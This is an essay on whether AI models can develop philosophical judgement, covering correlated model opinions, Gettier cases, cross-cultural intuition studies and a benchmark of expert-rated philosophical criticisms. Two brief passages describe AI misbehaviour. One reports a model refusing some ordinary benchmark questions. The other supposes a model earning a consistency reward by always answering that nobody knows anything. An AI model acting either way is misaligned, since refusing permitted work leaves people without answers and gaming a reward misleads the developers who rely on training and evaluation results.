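If philosophers can't settle a question, people might ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. Results so far suggest the systems often would. In 2026 Shi and Haupt, in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used data from 277 professional philosophers to test how well seven language models could simulate philosophers' answers. The models systematically made philosophers seem to disagree less than they do. Shi and Haupt warn against using such simulations where the range of opinion matters.

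An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had a language model play a population of physicists and philosophers of science and rate 30 statements. The model's average ratings were close to those of real people. For the philosophers, the averages differed by less than 10 percentage points on 19 of the 30 statements, and by 21.4 points at most. But a model could match the average without reproducing the disagreement. If half of a group rates a statement 0 out of 100 and the other half rates it 100, the average is 50, just as it is if everyone is undecided.

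Models can agree simply because they learned from the same writing. Suppose seven models learn from a body of philosophical writing in which 59% of authors think free will is compatible with determinism. If each model gives the most common answer in that writing, all seven will agree, turning a modest majority into a unanimous verdict without adding any new argument.

Models also seem to share habits of judgement that people lack. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgements of whether a message would change their minds with people's own reports. The models' agreement with people was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with one another considerably more. This matters for philosophy because a large part of the skill is being moved by good arguments. If the models all find the same bad argument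 persuasive, consulting more models won't reveal the mistake.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how varied models' messages remained over long conversations. Groups that mixed several model families ended with a diversity score of 0.249. Single-family groups scored 0.405, 0.346 and 0.219, so the mixed groups were less varied than two of the three. However, varied wording is not the same as varied opinion, and there were only three mixed runs.

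Some claims about uniformity are probably exaggerated. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported an "artificial hivemind". When they asked many models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The answers had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, but even answers that expressed different ideas scored about 0.7 when they responded to the same request. Several other methods found many more than two groups. One metaphor was still much more common than the rest, so the models were less uniform than they had seemed but far from independent.

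How strongly the models' agreement supports an answer depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose a philosophical question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each of seven models has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. If their errors are independent and all seven agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%.

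Now suppose there is a 50% chance that shared training has given all seven models the same answer, which has a 60% chance of being right. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The chance that all seven are right is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁷ = 0.314, and the chance that all seven are wrong is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁷ = 0.201. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.314 ÷ (0.314 + 0.201), or 61%, which is hardly better than the 60% for one model.

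Shared training does not weaken a Lean proof in this way. If seven similar models all believed a false theorem, a correct checker would still reject any proof they gave. In philosophy people would need some other reason to think the models had not just inherited the same mistake, and the best would be that they had learnt from different sources. Hume and the early Buddhists, for example, both concluded that there is no lasting self behind our experiences, apparently without any Buddhist influence on Hume, which makes their agreement more interesting than agreement between two philosophers who had the same teacher. Developers could try something similar by training one model only on European philosophy and another only on Indian philosophy, then asking both what makes someone the same person over time.

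## Gettier's cases, the axioms of set theory and the use of intuitions

Mathematicians and philosophers both start from claims that seem right before anyone has argued for them. A short proof can refute such a claim in mathematics, and people then give it up, but in philosophy an intuition is often the main evidence for an argument's most important premise. An AI system could therefore be excellent at proofs and still do badly at philosophy because its intuitions are poor.

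### Intuitions that proofs overturned

In the 1890s it seemed obvious that every clear condition picks out a set. "Is a teacup" picks out the set of teacups, and "is not a teacup" picks out the set of everything else. The second set isn't a teacup, so it is a member of itself, while the set of teacups is not. Frege built his system of arithmetic on a version of this principle. In 1901 Russell considered the condition "is a set that is not a member of itself". Suppose it picks out a set, R.

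- If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member of itself.
- If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so R can't exist and the principle is false. Russell wrote to Frege about this in June 1902, and within a week Frege replied that his system was in serious trouble. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced the principle with a weaker one, which lets a condition pick out a set only from the members of a set you already have. With the weaker principle, Russell's argument proves that no set contains everything, because for any set A, the members of A that aren't members of themselves form a set that can't belong to A.

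Many nineteenth-century mathematicians also thought that a curve without gaps must have a definite slope at nearly every point. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass described a continuous curve with no tangent anywhere. Teiji Takagi found an example in 1903 that is easier to understand. Write s(x) for the distance from x to the nearest whole number, which makes a zigzag, and add up smaller and smaller zigzags:

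T(x) = s(x) + s(2x)/2 + s(4x)/4 + s(8x)/8 + …

The terms after the first n never add more than 1/2ⁿ in total, so the sum meets Seidel's condition of uniform convergence and the curve is continuous. To look for its slope at a point, you can draw a straight line between the curve's values at the multiples of 1/2ⁿ on either side. All the terms after the first n are zero at both ends, and each of the first n adds either 1 or −1 to the line's slope. When you halve the gap, those contributions stay the same and one more term adds 1 or −1. The slope therefore changes by 1 every time and has no limit. At x = 1/3, for example, it alternates between 1 and 0.

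Charles Hermite wrote in 1893 that he turned away in horror from curves like these. But he didn't say the proofs were wrong, and mathematicians today accept that their predecessors' intuition was mistaken.

### Smith's ten coins

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it and you have good reasons for believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against this definition with two stories. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. Smith's belief is true and justified,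 but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
2. Smith does not know this.
3. So a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

Lean could easily confirm that the conclusion follows. The first premise is true because Gettier wrote the story that way, at least if people can have good reasons for false beliefs. The second premise is the verdict on the story. The argument fails if that verdict is wrong, but Gettier only calls it "clear" and explains it briefly.

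The claim that Russell's set R exists leads to a contradiction, while the claim that Smith knows in Gettier's case is strange but consistent. In 2003 Brian Weatherson argued that a simple definition of knowledge might be worth keeping even if it conflicts with our intuitions about a few unusual cases. Most philosophers disagree with him but can't prove him wrong.

The verdict has some independent support. In the eighth century the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who sees a mirage, takes it for water, and finds real water hidden under a rock at the same spot. He thought the traveller hadn't known there was water there.

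Philosophers then tried to repair the definition, and new counterexamples followed, as they had with polyhedra. One repair says that knowledge can't depend on a false belief, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. In 1976 Alvin Goldman published a case that tests this repair. Henry is driving through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. His belief that it is a barn doesn't seem to depend on any false belief. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, but others say he does, so the case can't settle whether the repair works.

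### Choosing the axioms of set theory

The fields differ less at the foundations of mathematics, because mathematicians can't prove their axioms without assuming others. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. In 1878 he conjectured what is now called the continuum hypothesis, that every infinite collection of real numbers is as large as either the whole numbers or all the real numbers.

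Gödel proved in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove the continuum hypothesis if the axioms are consistent, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that, under the same condition, they can't prove it either. Similarly, the ordinary rules of algebra don't settle whether 2 has a square root, because the fractions and the real numbers both obey the rules but only the real numbers contain a square root of 2. Gödel started with any universe of sets that obeys the axioms and kept only the sets you can build in stages by explicit definitions. The resulting universe still obeys the axioms, and the continuum hypothesis is true in it. Cohen instead added so many new real numbers that some collections of them were larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers.

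Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn had checked this independence result in Lean by 2020. So a proof assistant can confirm that the axioms don't settle the question, but it can't determine which axiom to add.

Gödel suggested in 1947 that there are two kinds of reason to accept a new axiom. It might seem true once you understand what a set is, or it might have so many good consequences that you should accept it as you would a successful theory in physics. The philosopher Penelope Maddy showed in *Believing the Axioms* (1988) that set theorists use both. The axiom of choice is an example. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that you can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.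 Most mathematicians keep the axiom despite this absurd-sounding result because so many useful theorems depend on it, and they accept that some sets of points are too scattered to have a volume.

One possible axiom, that the only sets are those in Gödel's smaller universe, would make the continuum hypothesis true. Maddy and most set theorists reject the axiom because they think set theory should allow as many kinds of set as possible, which is a judgement about what the subject is for. Experts also change their minds about the hypothesis. Hugh Woodin argued around 2000 that it was false, but later came to favour an approach on which it would be true.

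On this question, mathematicians are in much the same position as philosophers, with two important differences. Nearly all of mathematics can go on without an answer, and some proposed axioms have consequences that a computer could refute. For example, certain strong axioms imply that particular equations have no solutions in whole numbers, so finding a solution would show that the axiom was false. The consequences of a definition of knowledge are mostly verdicts on whether people like Smith and Henry know something, which we again have to judge by intuition.

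An AI system that is good at proofs could help set theorists by proving hundreds of consequences of a proposed axiom. But deciding whether those consequences made the axiom worth accepting would require mathematical taste.

### Arguments instead of intuitions

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy* that the dispute depends on what famous papers say. Gettier gives a reason for his verdict that Smith doesn't know. Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but he based it on the coins in Jones's. Deutsch reads this coincidence as an argument for the verdict, and thinks it makes no difference whether anyone finds the verdict intuitive.

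Critics ask why a coincidence should prevent Smith from knowing. An obvious answer is that you can't know something if you are right only by luck, but this principle has to distinguish luck in being right from luck in getting the evidence. A woman who happens to glance out of the window as a meteor passes is lucky to get her evidence, yet she knows that she saw a meteor. The main reason to draw the distinction is that it gives the right verdicts about Smith and the meteor. Cappelen and Deutsch are right that philosophers argue for their verdicts more than people sometimes suggest, but these arguments still seem to end in premises that people accept because they seem true.

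AI's success in mathematics would be more encouraging for philosophy if Cappelen and Deutsch were completely right, since a system that was good at arguments would need little else. If they are only partly right, the system also needs good judgement about where its arguments should start.

### Testing whether people share the verdict

If intuitions are evidence, it matters whether people share them. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the 66 students with Western backgrounds, 74% said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, compared with 43% of the 23 East Asian students and 39% of the 23 students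 of South Asian descent.

This seemed to show that philosophers were studying the intuitions of their own culture. But if two more of the East Asian students had agreed with the philosophers, a majority of that group would have agreed. Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the experiments with people from four sources, two of them online, and failed to reproduce the differences. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists another failed replication, in which Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan found no evidence of a cultural difference in judgments about the car case.

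Those studies used English. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home, and a hospital tells him it has admitted a woman with her name, so he believes his wife is in hospital. The patient is someone else, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack, so his belief is true by coincidence.

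The answers depended on how the question was worded. When Machery and colleagues simply asked whether the person in the story knew, more than 60% of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said yes. When participants could choose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", most people in all four countries chose the second. The wording may have encouraged that answer, but people chose it much less often for a story about ordinary knowledge, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. A bigger problem is that the analysis kept only 245 of the 521 participants, because it left out anyone who thought the belief in any of the stories was unjustified. The people who remained may have been unusually likely to think like philosophers.

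*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, used the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages and excluded a smaller proportion of its participants, keeping 2,230 of 2,838. On the question with the longer answers, roughly 70% to 90% of people at 23 of the sites said that Paul didn't actually know. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much. On the simple question, most people in Britain, Brazil and China said that Paul didn't know, while most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that he did.

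This study also gave participants three short arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The odds of sharing the philosophers' verdict were two to three times as high for people who solved all three puzzles as for people who solved none. This is modest evidence for the general-reasoning hypothesis in humans. But education might explain both results, since the analysis did not control for it, and earlier studies had found no effect of reflection on such verdicts. For unknown reasons, more conscientious people were also less likely to share the verdict. If 80% of the least conscientious people shared it, about 60% of the most conscientious would.

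*Registered Replication Report* describes an even larger experiment, with 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to say that someone knew something in an ordinary case as in a case like Gettier's. The difference varied between stories and was smallest for one about a counterfeit object.

The intuition about Gettier's cases is probably common to most cultures, though its strength depends on the story and the wording. This is a much better result for philosophers than the one in 2001. But this agreement doesn't show that the intuition is true, because the principle Russell refuted also seemed obvious to nearly everyone who considered it.

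Other intuitions are less stable. In 2007 Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events determine everything people do. Most people said no when asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully responsible for their actions, but when asked about a particular man who murdered his family, most people said that he was fully responsible. Sytsma and colleagues explain that some philosophers reply to findings like this by trusting experts' intuitions instead, but surveys of philosophers also show a lot of disagreement.

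### Where an AI system's intuitions come from

A language model gets its first judgements from the text it learns to predict, and developers then change them by rewarding some answers over others. Gettier cases appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model that gives the standard verdict on Smith's coins may only be repeating what it has read. New cases, or old cases with important details changed, are a better test.

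*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tried this with four models, including GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models closely matched people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario to alter the moral question. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of guilty prisoners than innocent ones, but the models mostly rated the two campaigns about the same. People also objected to setting traps for stray cats but not for rats, while the models objected to both. The models seemed to be responding to how similar the sentences looked. Today's far more capable models would probably notice the difference between guilty and innocent prisoners, but this kind of test is still useful with subtler changes.

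Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on early models and also found that how well the models matched people varied between experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the simple effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the effects in which the influence of one factor depended on another. Philosophical cases often depend on such interactions between factors. For instance, a false belief doesn't usually stop you knowing something else, but it does if your reasons for believing that other thing depend on it.

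People's judgements about free will change with how a case is described, so it isn't always desirable for models to match them. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* considers whether models' intuitions could be better than ours. In its experiment on free will, models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but their verdicts were still unreliable, because the framing of the scenarios and the order of the questions had a large influence on them.

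Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic that AI systems will have the starting points they need, arguing that systems trained on human writing will pick up many human intuitions and that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. This is a reply to the worry that a system which has never felt pain can't see why pain is bad. Advanced systems could even have better intuitions than humans if they avoid some human biases, such as our tendency to care about as much about a disaster that kills a thousand people as one that kills a million.

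Bentham's Bulldog also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent. Gettier's argument shows how this could happen. You can't consistently believe that knowledge is justified true belief, that Smith has a justified true belief and that Smith doesn't know, but logic alone doesn't determine which of these claims to give up. A system that started out more confident in the definition than in the claim that Smith doesn't know would conclude that he does, and its beliefs would then be consistent.

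The same problem is more serious in ethics. Suppose developers trained a model only on the writings of a society that kept slaves. The model would probably identify the conflict between the society's praise of freedom and its practice of slavery. It could resolve the conflict by condemning slavery or by concluding that freedom matters only for some people. Better reasoning would help it find both options, but whether it chose the right one might depend on how much weight it already gave to the slaves' interests. Real models learn from a much wider range of writing, which makes the wrong choice less likely, but people in the future may think that nearly all of today's writers shared some equally bad mistake.

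How much this matters depends partly on whether philosophical questions have objective answers. Carlsmith compares our intuitions to training data, which we try to extend to unfamiliar cases. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend them for some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may still want AI systems to extend them as we would, and teaching the systems would then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. If he is right, a system should learn its intuitions from human writing, although people from different cultures may want different results. But if there are objective answers, a system that learns our intuitions may also learn our mistakes.

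Success in mathematics is poor evidence on this point. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, they used axioms that mathematicians had already accepted. Claude showed excellent judgement about which methods might work, but it didn't have to decide which axioms to believe.

Developers could improve a model's intuitions a little without knowing the right answers. They could give it the same case in several wordings and reward it for reaching the same verdict each time, which would reduce the influence of framing. A model could earn this reward by always saying that nobody knows anything, so developers would also need pairs of cases that deserve different verdicts, like the guilty and innocent prisoners. Almost everyone agrees that the difference between the prisoners matters, but philosophers would have to agree on whether fake barns make a difference before developers could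 pair Henry with an ordinary driver who sees a barn where there are no fakes.

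## A set of rated philosophical criticisms and the transfer of mathematical training

Cooper and colleagues used arguments to test AI systems' philosophical judgement because people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. They showed models a position and a criticism of it, asked how good the criticism was, and compared the answers with experts' ratings. They wrote up the results in September 2025 and posted the paper in July 2026.

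### What the experts rated

The dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the criticisms. Experts rated each criticism from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
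- Strength is how far the criticism refutes those claims.
- Correctness is how much of the criticism is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can work out what it means.
- Dead weight is how much of it is padding.
- Single issue is how far it sticks to one point.
- Overall is how good it is, all things considered.

The overall rating starts from centrality × strength, and raters then adjust it for things like insight and errors. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would imply Z. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z by a third, from 75% to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the attack only halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6.

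Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. For example, pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism doesn't count as an argument against it. So a model can't do well just by knowing which views are popular.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that you can't derive a claim about what someone ought to do from premises that only describe how things are. One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

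1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one criticism, this fails because the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

The model's criticism confuses reporting a belief with endorsing it. Someone who thinks morality is nonsense can accept the first premise, just as an astronomer can accept that some people believe the Earth is flat. A better criticism, which the same experts rated 0.95, 1 and 1, is about the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. You could quibble that this premise would have no moral consequences if all her beliefs were about the weather, but the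 first criticism would still be wrong.

In its written reasoning, Claude noted that the first premise describes a belief, but then wrongly said that the belief's content introduced a hidden "ought". It didn't check whether someone could accept the premise and reject the moral claim. Cooper and colleagues say this kind of failure is fairly typical, because models often reach a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples made them more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes.

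This mistake had little to do with intuition. The first premise is only that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and it doesn't follow that he ought to. A model that can prove theorems should find this easy to see, so Claude probably had the skill and didn't use it.

### Better models and longer reasoning

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of criticisms of the same position and checked whether the model put them in the same order as Emery Cooper, the main rater. The error for a pair is 0 if the model's order matches hers, the difference between her two ratings if the order is reversed, and half that difference if there is a tie. The final score averages these errors over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

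The score measures only whether a model can tell which of two criticisms is better. Cooper rated the two criticisms of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1. A model that rated them 0.9 and 0.8 would have an error of 1, and one that rated both 0.9 would have an error of 0.5. A model that rated them 0.9 and 0.95 would have no error, even though it had badly overrated the first.

| Model | Weighted ranking error |
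|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so small differences between them mean little. Still, newer and larger models generally did better. Random guessing gets half the pairs wrong, so Cooper's ratings of two criticisms must differ by about 0.35 on average. A model that reversed about 23% of pairs with that average difference would have the same error as GPT-5.

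The other main finding points the opposite way. Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train this skill largely on mathematics and code. If the skill carried over to philosophy, switching it on should have reduced error. But it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error only from 0.090 to 0.086, and it increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Across ten comparisons, the reasoning version did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, with an average improvement of about 0.001. From this result, Cooper and colleagues guess that mathematical training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

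That may be right, but this comparison is a poor test of it. Every model received a prompt to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning did some reasoning. Switching extended reasoning off also doesn't undo a model's training. If mathematical practice had made Opus 4.1 better at judging arguments, it could have been better with extended reasoning on or off.

Comparing two models that differ mainly in their mathematical training avoids this problem. The company Mistral made Magistral Medium by giving an existing model, Mistral Medium 3, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This nearly tripled the model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest. On the philosophical criticisms, Magistral Medium's error was 0.141, compared with 0.145 for the original. The margin of error is 0.022 for each, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but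 any improvement was clearly much smaller than the one in mathematics.

With the following invented numbers, the two findings nearly cancel out. Suppose the probability that better models are better judges is 0.9 under the general-reasoning hypothesis and 0.6 under the verifier hypothesis. The 0.6 is fairly high because better models have also learnt more from philosophical writing. The first finding would then raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 60%. If the probability that extended reasoning doesn't help is 0.3 under the general-reasoning hypothesis and 0.5 under the verifier hypothesis, the second finding would then lower the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 60% to 47%.

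### How far to trust the ratings

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 criticisms, and four of the six raters wrote the paper, so a model that agreed with their ratings might only share one small group's standards. To check this, four of the raters independently rated the same 52 criticisms, two others rated some of them, and the group then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Individual raters' initial ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024 on the ranking measure when compared with the final average. GPT-5's error was 0.068, but with so few criticisms, its margin of error was as large as that figure.

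The raters largely agreed about the strength of one criticism even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This supports Cooper and colleagues' idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a criticism of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave this criticism overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, much as philosophers disagree about fake barns.

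A more practical problem is that a model could get a good score partly by recognising from the style who wrote each criticism. The long criticisms that the experts wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those that models wrote are disproportionately weak. The models were also bad at rating criticisms in absolute terms. Only a few of the best had a smaller average squared difference from the expert's overall rating than you would get by giving every criticism the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

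### The models of 2026

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 criticisms of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests. One measures consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of the decision-maker or accurate predictions of its behaviour. These questions have correct answers. The rated criticisms make up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each.

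The scoring has changed too, so the new results aren't comparable with the errors from 2025. According to Epoch AI, the score for judging criticisms is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The highest expected score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

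Models with stronger general capabilities still tend to be better judges. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Epoch AI's index of general capabilities also rose steadily after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without extended reasoning. So philosophical judgement improved while developers were training models to reason about checkable problems, but they were also improving much else.

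The match isn't perfect, because Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' top performers on many other tests, but each company has another model that scores higher on this index. Fable 5's score is also slightly unclear, because it refused some questions and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers to those instead.

Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort, so these results can't show whether extended reasoning has started to help. Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, on a test where Epoch AI puts the score from random guessing at 40%. On the index's other two tests, even the best models were well below the estimated ceiling. This gap fits the verifier hypothesis, which predicts that models will master questions with definite answers first, but the decision-theory questions may just be easier. They loosely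 estimate that in about August 2027, models will begin to approach the ceiling for judging criticisms.

### Whether one general ability explains the scores

If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at judging arguments, one explanation is that both skills depend on a general ability. Psychologists test for this with factor analysis, which measures how much of the variation in people's scores on many tests a single underlying number could explain. Researchers have applied similar methods to AI models.

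The share is usually large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. But the same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the coding test and a harder test of knowledge.

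Earlier studies disagree about how many factors there are, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). One study of 29 models found several related abilities, and two of these, comprehension and reasoning, had a correlation of 0.51. Another study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

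Creativity may be a broad ability too, distinct from reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests creativity in six domains. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation in scores among 83 models, and one still explained 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Coming up with new philosophical arguments might depend on this kind of creativity as well as on reasoning.

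These studies provide little evidence on whether philosophical ability belongs to the general factor. MMLU, the general knowledge test in the five-test study, includes multiple-choice questions on philosophy, but many of them test knowledge of what a particular philosopher thought. The best evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues, who noticed that their ranking of models resembled rankings based on other tests. This suggests that models with more general ability tend to judge arguments better, but the researchers didn't measure how strong the relationship is.

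Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that mathematical training improves anything else. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet are better at arithmetic because they are older. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have had more computing power, more text and better training of every kind, which would raise all their scores together.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model only on mathematics and tested whether this helped it on other tasks. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The table gives percentages on some of their tests.

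| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved its results on every other test. Imitation made it much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found this contrast across more than 20 existing models, so whether mathematical training helps with other tasks seems to depend heavily on the training method.

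They summarise transfer by dividing the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they report a ratio of about 80% on the other reasoning tests. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the ratio is about 15%. The untrained model may have done badly at planning partly because it didn't give its answers in the required form, in which case some of the improvement had little to do with reasoning.

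The improvements in science and coding are still good evidence that practice in mathematics can help with other subjects, which makes the general-reasoning hypothesis more plausible. But a program can mark the answers to all of these tests, and none of them tests philosophical argument. The obvious next step is to give Huan and colleagues' models the rated criticisms before and after training. The comparison between Mistral's two models suggests the improvement would be small.

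In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the rated criticisms in this way with a different kind of training. They taught four open models to avoid risky gambles with money and other resources, using 960 open-ended situations that call for decisions under uncertainty. The training changed the models' choices but had little effect on how well they judged philosophical criticisms. It was meant to change the models' preferences rather than their reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence against transfer.

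### Arguments in science

Scientific argument is closer to philosophy than coding is, because scientists must judge how well evidence supports a claim and reply to objections. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested models on seven tasks of this kind. OpenAI's o3, which was very good at mathematics, found testable claims in grant proposals with 96% accuracy, but was only 49.5% accurate at classifying sentences from researchers' replies to reviewers as agreeing, disputing or doing neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.5% on the second task, about the same as guessing.

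Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that strong general reasoning does not transfer to scientific argument. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't compare versions of a model with and without mathematical training, and o3 could have scored much lower without it. They also found that a far smaller model could beat o3 at classifying replies after training on the tasks themselves, so o3 may mainly have lacked practice at this unusual exercise.

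Some of their scores are also misleading. When models had to say whether a sentence supported a claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant, the correct answer was "irrelevant" about 98% of the time. A model could score about 98% by always giving that answer, so o3's 99% is much less impressive than it looks. For the writing tasks, a program compared each model's text with a human-written one. One of the measures, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording appears in the same order in both. Suppose a reviewer complained that a study was too small, and the researchers replied that they had added 200 participants. A model that pointed out a mistake in the reviewer's calculation might have given a better answer, but it would get a low score because it used different words. o3's score of 9.9 out of 100 for writing replies therefore shows very little about the quality of its arguments.

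*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with low scores. The study asked twelve leading models to apply moral principles and lay out the steps from premises to a verdict. Scores levelled off at about 0.5, but follow-up experiments suggested that this was largely due to the required format and the task's framing.

### Training on arguments

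If mathematical training doesn't carry over well, developers could train models on philosophical arguments directly. This seems to work when experts supply the ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple further training on the rated criticisms can bring out models' ability to evaluate this kind of reasoning. Since a little training was enough, the models probably already had much of the ability, and their scores before the training understated it.

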